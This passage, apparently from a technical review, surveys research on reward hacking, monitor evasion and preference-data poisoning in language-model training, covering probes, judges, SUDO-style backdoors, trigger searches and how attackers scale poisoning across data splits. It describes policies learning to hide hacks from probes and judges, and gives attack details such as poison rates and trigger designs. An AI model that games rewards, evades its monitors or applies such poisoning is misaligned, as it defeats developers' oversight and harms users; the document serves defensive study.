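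The monitors' performance fell further during training. With a lower threshold, the biography probe caught 68% of hacks in advance tests but only about 30% of those that emerged during training, partly because the team also used the monitors to penalize the policy. In the coding task, the policy still learned to hack in most runs with a penalty.

The policy got past the probe in two stages. It first moved towards hacks that the probe had always missed. Later its activations changed, so that the same text received a lower probe score than with the starting model's activations. A developer can measure this change by running a sample of text through both models and comparing the probe scores. A growing gap between the scores is itself a warning. When the team dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalizing them, the gap did not appear, although some runs still learned hacks that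 the probe missed.

When a judge monitored training, the policy learned to make its hacks look legitimate. It followed 29% of hacks with a block of explanation in monitored runs, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and printed neatly labelled test cases in 21% of hacks, compared with 5%. These tricks also worked on other judges. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy dropped by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. Adding a second or third judge would therefore have helped less than their separate test results suggested, much as with the reward-model ensembles whose members share errors.

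Random errors did far less damage. The team simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict and flipping it at random, and even a simulated monitor that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as the real ones. At 90% accuracy, a hack earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and there was no consistent mistake for training to exploit.

### When training pressure hides the evidence

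Google ran into a similar problem with written reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on this reasoning. Google reports that hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

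A developer who wants to use a measurement as a warning should keep it out of the reward. Otherwise, alarms may become rarer either because the behaviour has stopped or because the policy has learned to continue it without triggering them.

### A monitor built before the hacking starts

Probes trained on actual hacks can't be built until the hacks have happened. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built a monitor in advance from written examples. The policy, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, had to solve programming problems. The test software had three known holes, one of which let a program return an object that compares as equal to any answer. The prompt described the holes and included an instruction not to use them.

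They prepared the monitor in three steps:

1. Have another language model write 1,035 solutions with reasoning. About half use one of the holes, and the rest either consider cheating and reject it or never mention it.
2. Feed these texts through the original policy, which almost never cheats on its own, and record its activations.
3. Train a small network to compress the activations up to each word into 128 numbers. These numbers must be able to predict the next set, and the first of them must also indicate whether the text is cheating at that point.

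The approach is called representational effective theory, by analogy with physical theories that describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of tracking every molecule.

The policy then went through 360 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its rate of cheating from 0.25% to nearly 50%. The monitor had not seen the changed policy or anything it wrote. On 553 new answers, it flagged all 278 that cheated and 14 of the 275 labelled honest, a false positive rate of 5.1%. Ten of those 14 contained passages about exploiting the tests, including one in which the policy decided to cheat but ran out of space before writing any code.

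These figures are much better than those for the probes in Wong and colleagues' study, but the test was easier. The monitor's training examples showed the same three holes that the policy later used. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also chose the rule for flagging an answer (at least 20 words or word fragments scoring above 0.7) after looking at some of the changed policy's outputs. The training examples of cheating were shorter than the honest ones, so the monitor may have learned to rely partly on length.

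It is also unclear how much the new monitor's elaborate design adds. The team compared it with a linear probe, which scores each point in the text with a weighted sum of the activations. The new monitor was better at flagging answers that contained cheating and at locating the cheating within them, but this result comes from a single trained policy. When the team used each monitor to adjust the rewards in 720-step training runs, with three random seeds for each, cheating stayed near zero with both, and the resulting policies solved about the same number of problems.

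The way the team applied the monitor made a bigger difference. When they lowered the reward of flagged text, both monitors still detected nearly all the known cheating answers afterwards. In other runs, they added the monitor's score to the training loss, so each update directly pushed the activations towards a lower score. By step 720 of those runs, the monitors flagged none of the 278 known cheating answers in any of the three seeds.

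The cheating passages still scored higher than the rest, and the main version of the new monitor still had an AUROC above 0.99 for individual words, but all the scores had dropped below the old threshold. A developer could catch this failure by keeping a set of known bad answers and running them through every checkpoint. If the monitor stops flagging them, it can't be relied on to flag new bad answers.

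### From flagged answers to an alarm

None of the three autumn studies uses detection delay (the number of training steps between the first hacks and an alarm) as a main measure, but the figures from Ustaomeroglu and Qu allow a rough estimate of it.

At the start of training, when 0.25% of answers cheat, a monitor that catches every case and has a false positive rate of 5.1% is right in only about one of every 21 flags. Reading individual flags is mostly a waste of time then, and counting them is more useful. Each training step in these runs produced 64 answers, so a step without cheating should give about three false flags, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If the alarm goes off at nine flags, a little more than three standard deviations above normal, cheating has to reach about 9% of answers before a typical step triggers it. Pooling ten steps gives 640 answers and lowers that level to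 about 3%, with the alarm set the same number of standard deviations above normal.

These figures assume that false flags are independent. But the 64 answers are 16 attempts at each of four problems, and one odd problem could produce a cluster of false flags, so a real threshold would have to be higher.

By the same calculation, rare behaviour is hard to detect. If one answer in a thousand is bad, it takes about 480,000 answers for the extra flags to stand out by three standard deviations, but a 720-step run of this kind produces only about 46,000. A lower false positive rate would help, and so would checking only the kinds of prompt where the behaviour occurs, if the developer knows them.

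### Predicting when hacking will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to forecast reward hacking before a training run begins. They define its onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack the reward. Their tasks were programming problems in which the policy could overwrite the tests or hard-code the expected outputs. Across 325 runs, the policy's initial hacking rate predicted the onset poorly. Some policies that hacked more at the start reached the onset later.

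SimHack works by simulation. For each training prompt, it keeps the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every step it draws a batch of imaginary answers and updates the probabilities:

new probability ∝ α × old probability + β

The values of α and β depend on the answers in the batch, including answers to other prompts, so a hack that succeeds on one problem can make hacks more likely on the rest. SimHack learns these effects from a few real runs. (The actual implementation applies the update to the logarithms of the odds.)

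In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the set-ups had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real order. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because identical runs can differ greatly. The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the training prompts. In real training, the onset of hacking was on average 96.6% later with these orderings than with four standard ones.

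The study also found that sampling more answers per prompt can bring the onset forward. If the policy hacks a problem in 0.5% of its attempts, a group of 16 answers has an 8% chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance. Once a hack appears, GRPO rewards it according to how far it stands above the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

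If a hack is the only one of 16 answers to pass the tests, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If seven honest answers also pass, the hack's advantage falls to 1. Training therefore reinforces hacks most strongly on hard problems, where few honest answers pass. This may explain why, in the study by Wong and colleagues, the model learned to hack in all the unmonitored runs on hard programming problems, compared with 60% of those on easier ones. A developer who logs reward by difficulty should look closely at any run in which reward on the hardest problems suddenly matches reward on the easy ones.

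SimHack is a planning tool, not a detector. It learns from runs in which a separate detector has already labelled every answer, so it cannot forecast a hack that nobody knows how to recognize. It also places the onset of hacking at the point where half of all answers are hacks, which would be far too late for an alarm.

### Planted text in shared training

Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief* describes an attack on GRPO training shared among participants who may not know each other. Each participant writes answers to maths or programming problems and sends them to the others, and everyone scores all the answers and updates their own model. The attacker corrupts the answers, which can poison GRPO even when the reward comes from a fixed rule. This is not preference poisoning, because the preference pairs and the reward are left intact.

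The attack works because GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit. An attacker submits a solution with the correct final answer but inserts the phrase "All hail to the thief" in the reasoning. The correct answer earns the whole text full reward, so the other models learn the phrase along with the maths. In a subtler version, the reasoning includes the false equation 2 + 2 = 5 without affecting the result. When a quarter of the participants were malicious, the planted text spread to nearly all the honest models' answers within 20 rounds. Monitoring total reward would not detect the attack, since the planted answers are correct.

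Gensyn tested two defences. If all the participants run the same model, each can check how likely its own copy is to write the submitted text. Most words in a normal solution are likely, but an inserted line about a thief is very unlikely. If the participants run different models, a separate language model checks whether each solution is accurate, relevant and free of unnecessary text, and rejected solutions get no reward.

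| Defence | Irrelevant phrase | False equation |
|---|---|---|
| Checking word probabilities | All detected | About 20% detected |
| Language model as judge | Over 90% blocked | About 95% blocked |

The company reports these rates in its own summary of the research but gives no false positive rates, so readers cannot tell how many honest solutions the defences would reject. The judge's figures are for maths problems. Gensyn could not get the judge to work on programming problems, where planted code is harder to assess.

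Detecting 20% of the false equations would barely slow the attack. If a quarter of the answers are poisoned and the defence removes a fifth of those, poisoned answers still make up 21% of what remains. Blocking 95% would reduce that share to under 2%. The probability check might also weaken over time, because a model that has already learned the phrase no longer assigns it a low probability. Checking against a saved copy of the starting model would avoid this, but that copy would also assign low probabilities to things the policy had legitimately learned.

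### What should carry over to poisoning

None of these results except Gensyn's involves an attacker, and the three autumn studies used tasks with deliberately built-in flaws. But some of the results should apply to poisoned rewards, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common. A rare answer that a poisoned reward model favours should spread as SimHack describes. In the brand attacks that Baumgärtner and colleagues recorded, a few early mentions did multiply this way over rounds of selection. Sampling more answers per prompt should also help a policy find the answers the attacker wants.

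The danger of penalizing a monitored signal should also apply here. Suppose a developer notices that the policy keeps recommending one brand and penalizes mentions of its name. If the reward model still favours the brand, training will reward any way of promoting it that avoids the name, such as describing the product or criticizing its rivals. The name would disappear from the outputs, but the reward model would still be poisoned.

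The results for activations are less likely to carry over to poisoned reward models. In the coding experiments, the policy had a task and a forbidden shortcut, and the monitor could look for signs that the policy was choosing the shortcut. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's policy even wrote about the "hack" it was about to use. There is no similar conflict when a policy praises Coca-Cola because a poisoned reward model prefers such answers, since its training treats that praise as part of a good answer. A probe for deception or cheating would therefore have little to detect. A probe for Coca-Cola would require the developer to know the target, and a developer who knew it could more easily search the text for the name.

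Judges should do well against poison that makes an answer visibly worse, as Gensyn's did with irrelevant phrases in maths solutions. They should do worse against a plausible brand recommendation or a slight political slant, which may not look like an error. In the studies of hacking, researchers could check their detectors against hidden tests or Wikipedia. An open-ended question about which drink to serve has no such check, so a developer would find it much harder to measure a monitor's detection rate.

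The largest difference is how often the behaviour appears. The hacks in these experiments spread to a large share of the training answers, so even mediocre measurements were informative. An attacker can aim for a much rarer behaviour. If the poison responds only to a trigger that is absent from the training prompts, it may not show up in the rewards, outputs or activations that the developer logs.

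## Backdoors that stay silent until a trigger appears

An attacker can use a trigger to confine the poison's effects to prompts that almost nobody types. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted one through preference data, and later researchers have used their poisoned models to test detectors. The language models are now old, but the experiment measured the reward model and the policy separately, each with and without the trigger.

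### The word "SUDO"

The attacker in this experiment is an annotator. The data came from the harmlessness part of the helpful-harmless dataset, in which the person who wrote each prompt also chose between the two responses. The attacker writes a harmful request, adds the word "SUDO" at the end and labels the more harmful response as better. If the attack works, anyone who knows the word can use it to get answers that the model would otherwise refuse to give.

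Rando and Tramèr simulated this attack by adding the trigger word to some of the existing prompts and swapping their labels. They trained reward models based on Llama 2, then used the smaller ones to train policies with PPO. The table shows how often the reward models scored the safer response higher on test pairs.

| Poison rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
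| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Poisoning 212 pairs (0.5%) made both reward models prefer the harmful response more than half the time when the trigger was present. At a 10% poison rate, the smaller model's accuracy with the trigger was 27.2%, about what a model that is normally right 73% of the time would score if it reversed every judgement. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed at any poison rate.

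Corrupting the policy took about ten times as much poison. With one pass of PPO, the backdoor appeared in both sizes of policy only when the poison rate reached 5%. A rate of 3% was enough if the team trained for two passes. It was also enough if they poisoned only prompts about murder, but then the backdoor spread little to other subjects. At 5% and above, the trigger produced harmful answers on subjects that the poison had not covered, while answers to ordinary prompts stayed about as safe as before.

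The policy is harder to corrupt because the attacker does not write its responses. The policy has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt by itself before the reward model can reward that answer. Poisoning more of the reward model's training data gives the policy more chances to do this, since the developer in this experiment reuses the reward model's prompts to train the policy.

However, a poison rate below 5% can still create a backdoor. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) also trained policies with PPO and planted the same word at a poison rate of 1%. Two small models then gave harmful answers to about 62% of violent requests containing the word, compared with 23% to 24% of normal prompts.

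Rando and Tramèr mention that, as a precaution, one person could write each prompt and another could label the responses. An attacker could still write prompts containing "SUDO", but an honest labeler would label the safer response as better.

### Why both kinds of monitoring miss it

Suppose a developer has one clean reward model and one trained on data with a 10% poison rate. On prompts without the trigger, both are right about three-quarters of the time, and nothing suggests they would disagree more than two clean models do. On triggered prompts, they must disagree on at least 46% of pairs, based on the 7B figures (73.3% minus 27.2%). That would stand out against the 25% to 40% estimated earlier for ordinary pairs. At a 0.5% poison rate, the minimum is 31%, which is within that range, although the poisoned model would still lean consistently towards harmful answers.

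Fresh test prompts would not contain the trigger word, so the developer should compare the reward models on the training pairs, the only data certain to contain it. The comparison also needs a clean model. Randomly splitting the data into 20 parts would not provide one, since each part would get about 11 of the 212 poisoned pairs. Voting by policies trained on disjoint data has the same limitation as fresh test prompts, since votes on ordinary prompts don't show how the policies would vote on triggered ones.

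As in the earlier soft-drink example, average reward barely changes. If 0.5% of the training prompts carry the trigger and their reward rises by 2 points, the overall average rises by only 0.01, while a separate curve for those prompts shows the full 2-point rise. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer would need to average about 90,000 answers to detect the 0.01 rise at three standard errors, but only three answers to detect the rise on the separate curve.

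It is hard to know which prompts belong on that curve. If the trigger is a fixed word, the developer could look for unusual strings that recur in the prompts and plot the reward for prompts containing each one. Two hundred prompts ending in "SUDO" would be easy to find this way. Plotting rewards can't reveal a trigger that never appears in the prompts used for reinforcement learning.

### A competition to find the trigger

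A developer who suspects a backdoor can also search for the trigger in the finished model. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest to do this. The organizers poisoned five copies of Llama 2 7B, each with a different trigger, and gave participants a clean reward model. For each copy, participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question.

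Twelve teams submitted valid entries. Without a trigger, the reward model gave the answers an average score of 2.4, where higher means safer. The planted triggers lowered this average to −7.5. The best team's strings lowered it to −6.7, the second team's to −5.9 and the third's to −4.1. Five teams failed to get it below zero. The second team found one trigger exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice") and another except for its final exclamation mark ("GlobalWarmingIsReal!").

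The two best teams relied on comparing the five models. Each model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The teams reasoned that training on a trigger would shift the embeddings of the trigger's tokens, so they looked for tokens whose embeddings in one model differed most from those in the other four. For each of four models, this narrowed the winning team's search from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. There are then at most 916 million possible five-token strings, compared with more than 10²² for the full vocabulary.

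Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several sibling models poisoned with different triggers. A developer would have the model from before preference training, but ordinary words would probably have shifted since then too, making the trigger harder to pick out. The participants had other advantages. They knew that every model had a backdoor and what the backdoor did, the organizers hinted that some triggers were readable English, and the poison rate was 25%, five times what the original attack needed.

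A search can also succeed without finding the planted trigger. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, the winning team found a string that shared no tokens with the trigger and produced even more harmful answers than the trigger did. Such a string shows that the model is unsafe, but it doesn't prove that anyone poisoned it, because researchers have found similar strings for ordinary models. It also gives the developer nothing to look up in the training data, whereas the exact trigger would lead them to the poisoned pairs and perhaps to the person who submitted them.

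*From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a different approach, training the backdoored model to name its own trigger. The model proposes candidate triggers and earns a reward for good ones. Early in training, hardly any of its guesses earned a meaningful reward, so it tended to settle on poor ones. To address this, the researchers saved good guesses and reused them in later training steps.

### Looking inside the reward model

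A trigger has to change something inside the reward model to reverse its judgement. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether a detector can pick up that change, using a model that Rando and Tramèr trained with a 10% poison rate and published. Adding the trigger "SUDO" reversed 92.5% of the judgements that the model had originally got right.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set, here 16,384. Individual features often correspond to recognizable concepts, whereas the raw activations mix many concepts together. The detector works in three steps:

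1. Record the reward model's activations for both responses in a pair and convert them into features.
2. Take the difference between the two responses on each feature.
3. Give these differences to a small classifier trained to distinguish triggered pairs from ordinary ones.

| Input to the detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 92.7% | 0.982 |
| Raw activations | 54.3% | 0.611 |
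| Raw activations, simpler linear classifier | 53.3% | 0.593 |
| Main directions of variation in the activations | 34.5% | 0.327 |

The features clearly helped, but part of the gap may be an artefact. An AUROC of 0.327 is well below chance, so that detector was systematically wrong. This could happen if the random split put the ordinary version of a pair in the training set and the triggered version in the test set, because a classifier that recognized the pair would then give the wrong label. The description of the split does not rule this out.

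The larger limitation is that the classifier was trained and tested on the same trigger word, "SUDO". A developer who already knew the word could find it with a text search. The study did not test whether a classifier trained on some triggers recognizes a new one, but it did test new versions of two other manipulations on a different reward model. Accuracy fell from 93.9% to 83.1% when the researchers changed the wording of misleading notes added to the responses, and from 94.6% to 72.5% when a different language model wrote the paraphrases. An unfamiliar trigger might cause a similar or larger drop.

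If one pair in a thousand contained the trigger, a detector that was 92.7% accurate on both triggered and ordinary pairs would be right about only one in every 80 or so pairs it flagged.

The same study offers better evidence that the backdoor depends on a small part of the model. Suppressing the 200 features most activated by the trigger restored the correct preference on 95.1% of triggered pairs, and the model still judged 95.6% of ordinary pairs correctly. Suppressing 200 random features restored it on only 14.1% of triggered pairs. This could be a useful repair once a developer has found the trigger, but here too, choosing the features requires examples that contain it.

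### Ranking the training pairs by safety

*SAFER* applies sparse autoencoders to the preference data. The researchers trained reward models on about 102,000 safety-related pairs and looked for features that were much more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated how relevant these features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32. They then scored each pair by how much safer its preferred response looked than its rejected one.

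The ranking can be used for both attack and defence. Flipping the labels of the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 92.3% to 83.1%, while flipping random pairs did no harm. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised accuracy to 94.2%. The larger model's accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 94.9% to 96.5%.

A pair poisoned with "SUDO" should rank near the bottom, because the response labelled as better is the harmful one. The ranking might catch such pairs without anyone knowing the trigger, which neither the activation classifier nor a text search can do. This is untested, because the main experiments removed noise already in the data and planted no triggers. Pairs mislabelled by honest mistake would also rank low, and the method would miss a trigger for behaviour unrelated to safety, such as praising a brand.

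### Triggers that are a kind of prompt

The search becomes harder when no single word or phrase activates the backdoor. In the attack by Dutta and colleagues, the trigger is an angry tone combined with a violent request. They used many different angry messages in the poisoned pairs and then tested the model on messages it had not seen.

Llama-3.1-8B, trained with DPO and an angry-tone trigger at a poison rate of 10%, gave harmful answers to 85.6% of violent requests accompanied by an unfamiliar angry message. A model poisoned with "SUDO" instead did so for 51.2% of the same kind of prompt, so the angry-tone poison added about 34 percentage points. Since these prompts did not contain "SUDO", the 51.2% rate is high and suggests that these models were not very safe to begin with. At a poison rate of 1%, the figures were 71.7% and 47.8%.

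Counting repeated strings would probably fail here, because each angry message appears only two to four times in the training data. Looking for strange text would not help much either. The angry messages raised the prompts' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text, by only 2.7%, compared with 59% for adding "SUDO".

Dutta and colleagues tried six existing defences on a smaller model that gave harmful answers to 75.8% of prompts with unseen angry messages. Five left the rate above 70%, and the sixth, which merges the suspect model with another one, lowered it to 53.2%. The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 different amounts of information and asked it to audit the training data. It caught more poison and raised fewer false alarms when told that the triggers were emotional, and did better still when given the linguistic signs to look for. A developer would rarely have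 this information in advance.

However, ordinary users may set off a broad trigger by accident, since people write angry messages but have no reason to type "SUDO". A safety test that varied the tone of its requests could also expose the backdoor without searching for a secret word. A developer could also plot rewards separately for angry and calm prompts. There are many plausible categories to check, but far fewer than there are possible strings.

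### Backdoors without a reward model

Reward ensembles are no use when a program calculates the reward. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models trained with GRPO on maths, science and programming problems, where a program checks each answer. They added 200 prompts, about 2% of the training set, without changing the checker. On these prompts, the policy was more likely to earn the reward by complying with a harmful request than by refusing it.

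The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After training on the poisoned data, the models gave harmful answers to 60–76% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with 11–26% for models trained only on clean prompts. Without the trigger, the two groups' safety scores differed by at most 0.6 points.

The training curves matched the earlier calculation. Overall reward looked normal, and so did entropy, which measures how varied the policy's outputs are. On the poisoned prompts alone, harmful answers became steadily more common and the spread of rewards shrank. The maths experiment added 200 poisoned prompts to about 8,000 clean ones. If a correct answer earns one point, going from zero to full marks on every poisoned prompt would raise the average reward by only 0.024.

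Disagreement among reward models would not reveal this attack, because the checker's verdicts are correct. A developer could instead train separate policies on disjoint sets of prompts. If the prompts were split randomly into 20 sets, each policy would train on about ten poisoned prompts. That might be too few to implant the backdoor, since Guo and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned prompts, not their share of the data. They did not test this defence.

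The four defences that Guo and colleagues did test were weak. On a model with 3 billion parameters, they reduced attack success from 68.9% to between 56.5% and 61.5%. Two of them worked much better against a backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning, cutting its success from 78.8% to 28.5% and 23.5%. The attack's main drawback is its trigger, a long set of instructions that Guo and colleagues acknowledge is easier to detect than a single word. Searching for long passages repeated across the training prompts would be a sensible first check.

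Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor even when the prompts are clean and the reward is sound. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a nearly dormant backdoor before reinforcement learning began. Ordinary training strengthened it because the hidden behaviour helped the policy earn reward. The behaviour then appeared on about 30% of triggered prompts in one model and 73% in another, compared with 0% and 7% of prompts without the trigger, respectively.

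## Attackers who know the defence

Researchers publish most defences in full, so a developer should expect some attackers to know them. An adaptive attacker, who designs the poison around the defence, will often get past it. The developer should therefore judge a defence by how many more poisoned pairs or accounts, and how much more access, such an attacker needs to defeat it.

### Share or number

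With random splits, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on whether the attack's success is determined by their share of the data or by their count. If the share matters, an attack that works on one model works on every random split without extra poisoned examples. If a model must be trained on a fixed number of poisoned examples, n, the attacker needs about n × S of them to poison S splits.

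Suppose n is 100 and S is 20. A hundred poisoned pairs would corrupt one model trained on everything. With 2,000 pairs spread at random, the average split gets 100, so about half the splits reach the threshold. A 95% chance of infecting all 20 takes about 2,600. An attacker who can predict where each pair will land could instead put 1,100 pairs into 11 splits and win every vote, so the developer should add a secret key to the hash. (The voting certificate doesn't need the key, because its proof already allows for an attacker who knows the assignment.)

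The strongest evidence that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, rather than their share of the training data, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few at any size, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

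They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, using a trigger that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Their fitted curve implies that 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. However, the larger datasets added only harmless instructions to the clean data. The number of harmful requests with refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so making the dataset bigger did not add refusals that could counteract the poison.

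PoisonBench seems to point the other way, because Fu and colleagues related the mention rate to the poison rate. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the line they fitted was:

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

Here f is the share of triggered answers that name Tesla, and r is the poison rate. The dataset size was fixed, so one percentage point always meant about 1,600 pairs, and a line based on the number of poisoned pairs would fit equally well.

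The two readings give very different mention rates for 20 random splits. At a poison rate of 3%, the formula gives a mention rate of 4.5%. If the effect depends on the share of poisoned pairs, every split model keeps that rate. If it depends on their number, a split with 240 poisoned pairs behaves like the full dataset at a poison rate of 0.15%, and the mention rate falls to 0.08%, barely above the 0.06% that the formula gives with no poison.

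*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the share of poisoned data clearly decided the outcome. The researchers fine-tuned models on answers from another model instructed to love a particular entity, such as Catholicism, after filtering out mentions of it. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is also 40% poisoned. A reader's comment on the researchers' forum post, *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, suggests why this differs from results for backdoors. Clean data never contains a backdoor's rare trigger, so it does not counteract the backdoor. A general fondness for Catholicism affects answers to ordinary prompts, so training on clean answers to such prompts counteracts it.

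| Study | Training | Planted behaviour | What predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Gibberish, another language or harmful answers after a rare trigger | Number |
| Guo and colleagues | GRPO with a program as checker | Harmful answers after a trigger | Number |
| Draganov and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | A general liking for an entity | Share |
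| Fu and colleagues | DPO on one dataset | A brand or topic after an everyday phrase | Either, since both rose together |

Other results don't fit either rule neatly. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated an attacker who promotes one entity over another in public online discussions. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the promoted entity by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points, so 100 times as much poison had about six times the effect. After instruction tuning, the increases shrank to 1.8, 5.5 and 7.4 points. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison also changes with model size and during training.

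None of these experiments measured a separate reward model, so neither Souly and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues settle the question for reward ensembles. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests that either rule could apply, depending on the poison. If the data contains honest comparisons about a brand, the poison has to outweigh them, and random splits preserve that balance. If the poison depends on a rare trigger, no honest pair contains it, and the attack works if the model sees enough examples to learn the trigger. Random splits should then increase the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs.

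A small experiment could test whether how well a reward model learns the attacker's preference depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the training data. A researcher would train one reward model on 8,000 pairs with 80 poisoned, another on 160,000 pairs with 80 poisoned, and a third on 160,000 pairs with 1,600 poisoned. The first two should learn the preference equally well if the number matters, while the first should match the third if the share matters.

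If the number of poisoned pairs turns out to matter, comparing the split models only with each other could miss an attack. Suppose a model needs 100 poisoned pairs to learn a trigger, and the attacker supplies 500. Each of 20 splits gets about 25, so none of the split models learns the trigger and they all agree. A model trained on the full dataset does learn it. The developer would see the difference only by comparing the full model with the split models on the training pairs. That comparison will raise some false alarms, because a model with 20 times as much data also learns more about rare but legitimate subjects.

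### Poison that needs clean data

Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that was instructed to answer in German. The prompt for each list contained the name Michael. The resulting model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

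Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show whether the odd behaviour belongs to the task or to the name. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is:

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists tying what the model learns to the task or the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, the full mixture gives a strength of 76%. Dividing the mixture at random into 20 splits lowers the strength to 14% in each, although the share of poison stays the same. The poisoned examples alone give 3%.

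The last figure suggests that when developers split data by source, a model trained only on the corrupt source could look harmless even though the final model, trained on all the data, has the backdoor. The risk is greatest when every pair from that source contains the trigger, because an annotator who poisons only some pairs also supplies pairs without the trigger for contrast. Adding the same set of trusted pairs to every split could guard against this. This is all extrapolation, because Clarke and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning and a small image classifier, not preference data.

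### One attacker with many accounts

When the data is split by source, the attacker needs more accounts rather than more pairs. In the earlier example of 100 annotators and ten reward models, each split contains about 50 honest comparisons between a neutral answer and one that promotes the brand, and annotators choose the neutral answer in 45 of them. Slightly more than 40 poisoned pairs in a split are therefore enough to reverse the preference of the model trained on it.

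If the developer splits the data at random, a single annotator with about 450 poisoned pairs will usually win the vote. Splitting by annotator limits that person to one vote out of ten. To win, the attacker then needs accounts in six different splits, which takes about eight accounts on average if the developer assigns them at random. Each account has to poison only about 41 of its 1,000 labels and can answer the rest honestly, so the total falls to about 330 poisoned pairs. A test that reports only the poison rate would therefore make splitting by annotator look worse than splitting at random, even though the attacker now needs about eight accounts instead of one.

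Collusion also makes the culprits harder to trace. Developers can find an account that acts alone in its split by leaving out one annotator at a time and retraining. This method still works within a split when eight accounts collude, but the developer no longer has a clean majority to show which splits are wrong. Testing every possible group of colluders is infeasible, since there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight annotators from 100.

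A developer can respond by splitting the data by whatever an attacker would find hardest to obtain in large numbers, such as verified people, payment accounts or vendors. Accounts that appear to belong together should go into the same split. Thumbs-up clicks from anonymous users may have no such identifier. Larger groups also leave fewer splits, so a developer who keeps each vendor's data together may end up with only three or four votes.

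### When the model writes the poison

Annotators often judge responses written by the policy itself. *Alignment Tampering* examines what happens when the policy's better answers share an unwanted feature. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, if a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the best response mentioned AI, compared with 0.12% in which only the worst did. In a survey of human annotators, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%.

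The labels were accurate, since the winning answers were better. But a label doesn't record the reason for a preference, so the reward model learned to reward mentions of AI as well as quality. Training with PPO or DPO raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Best-of-N selection produced similar growth in nine other biases, including promotion of Tesla, sexist claims and a tendency towards self-preservation.

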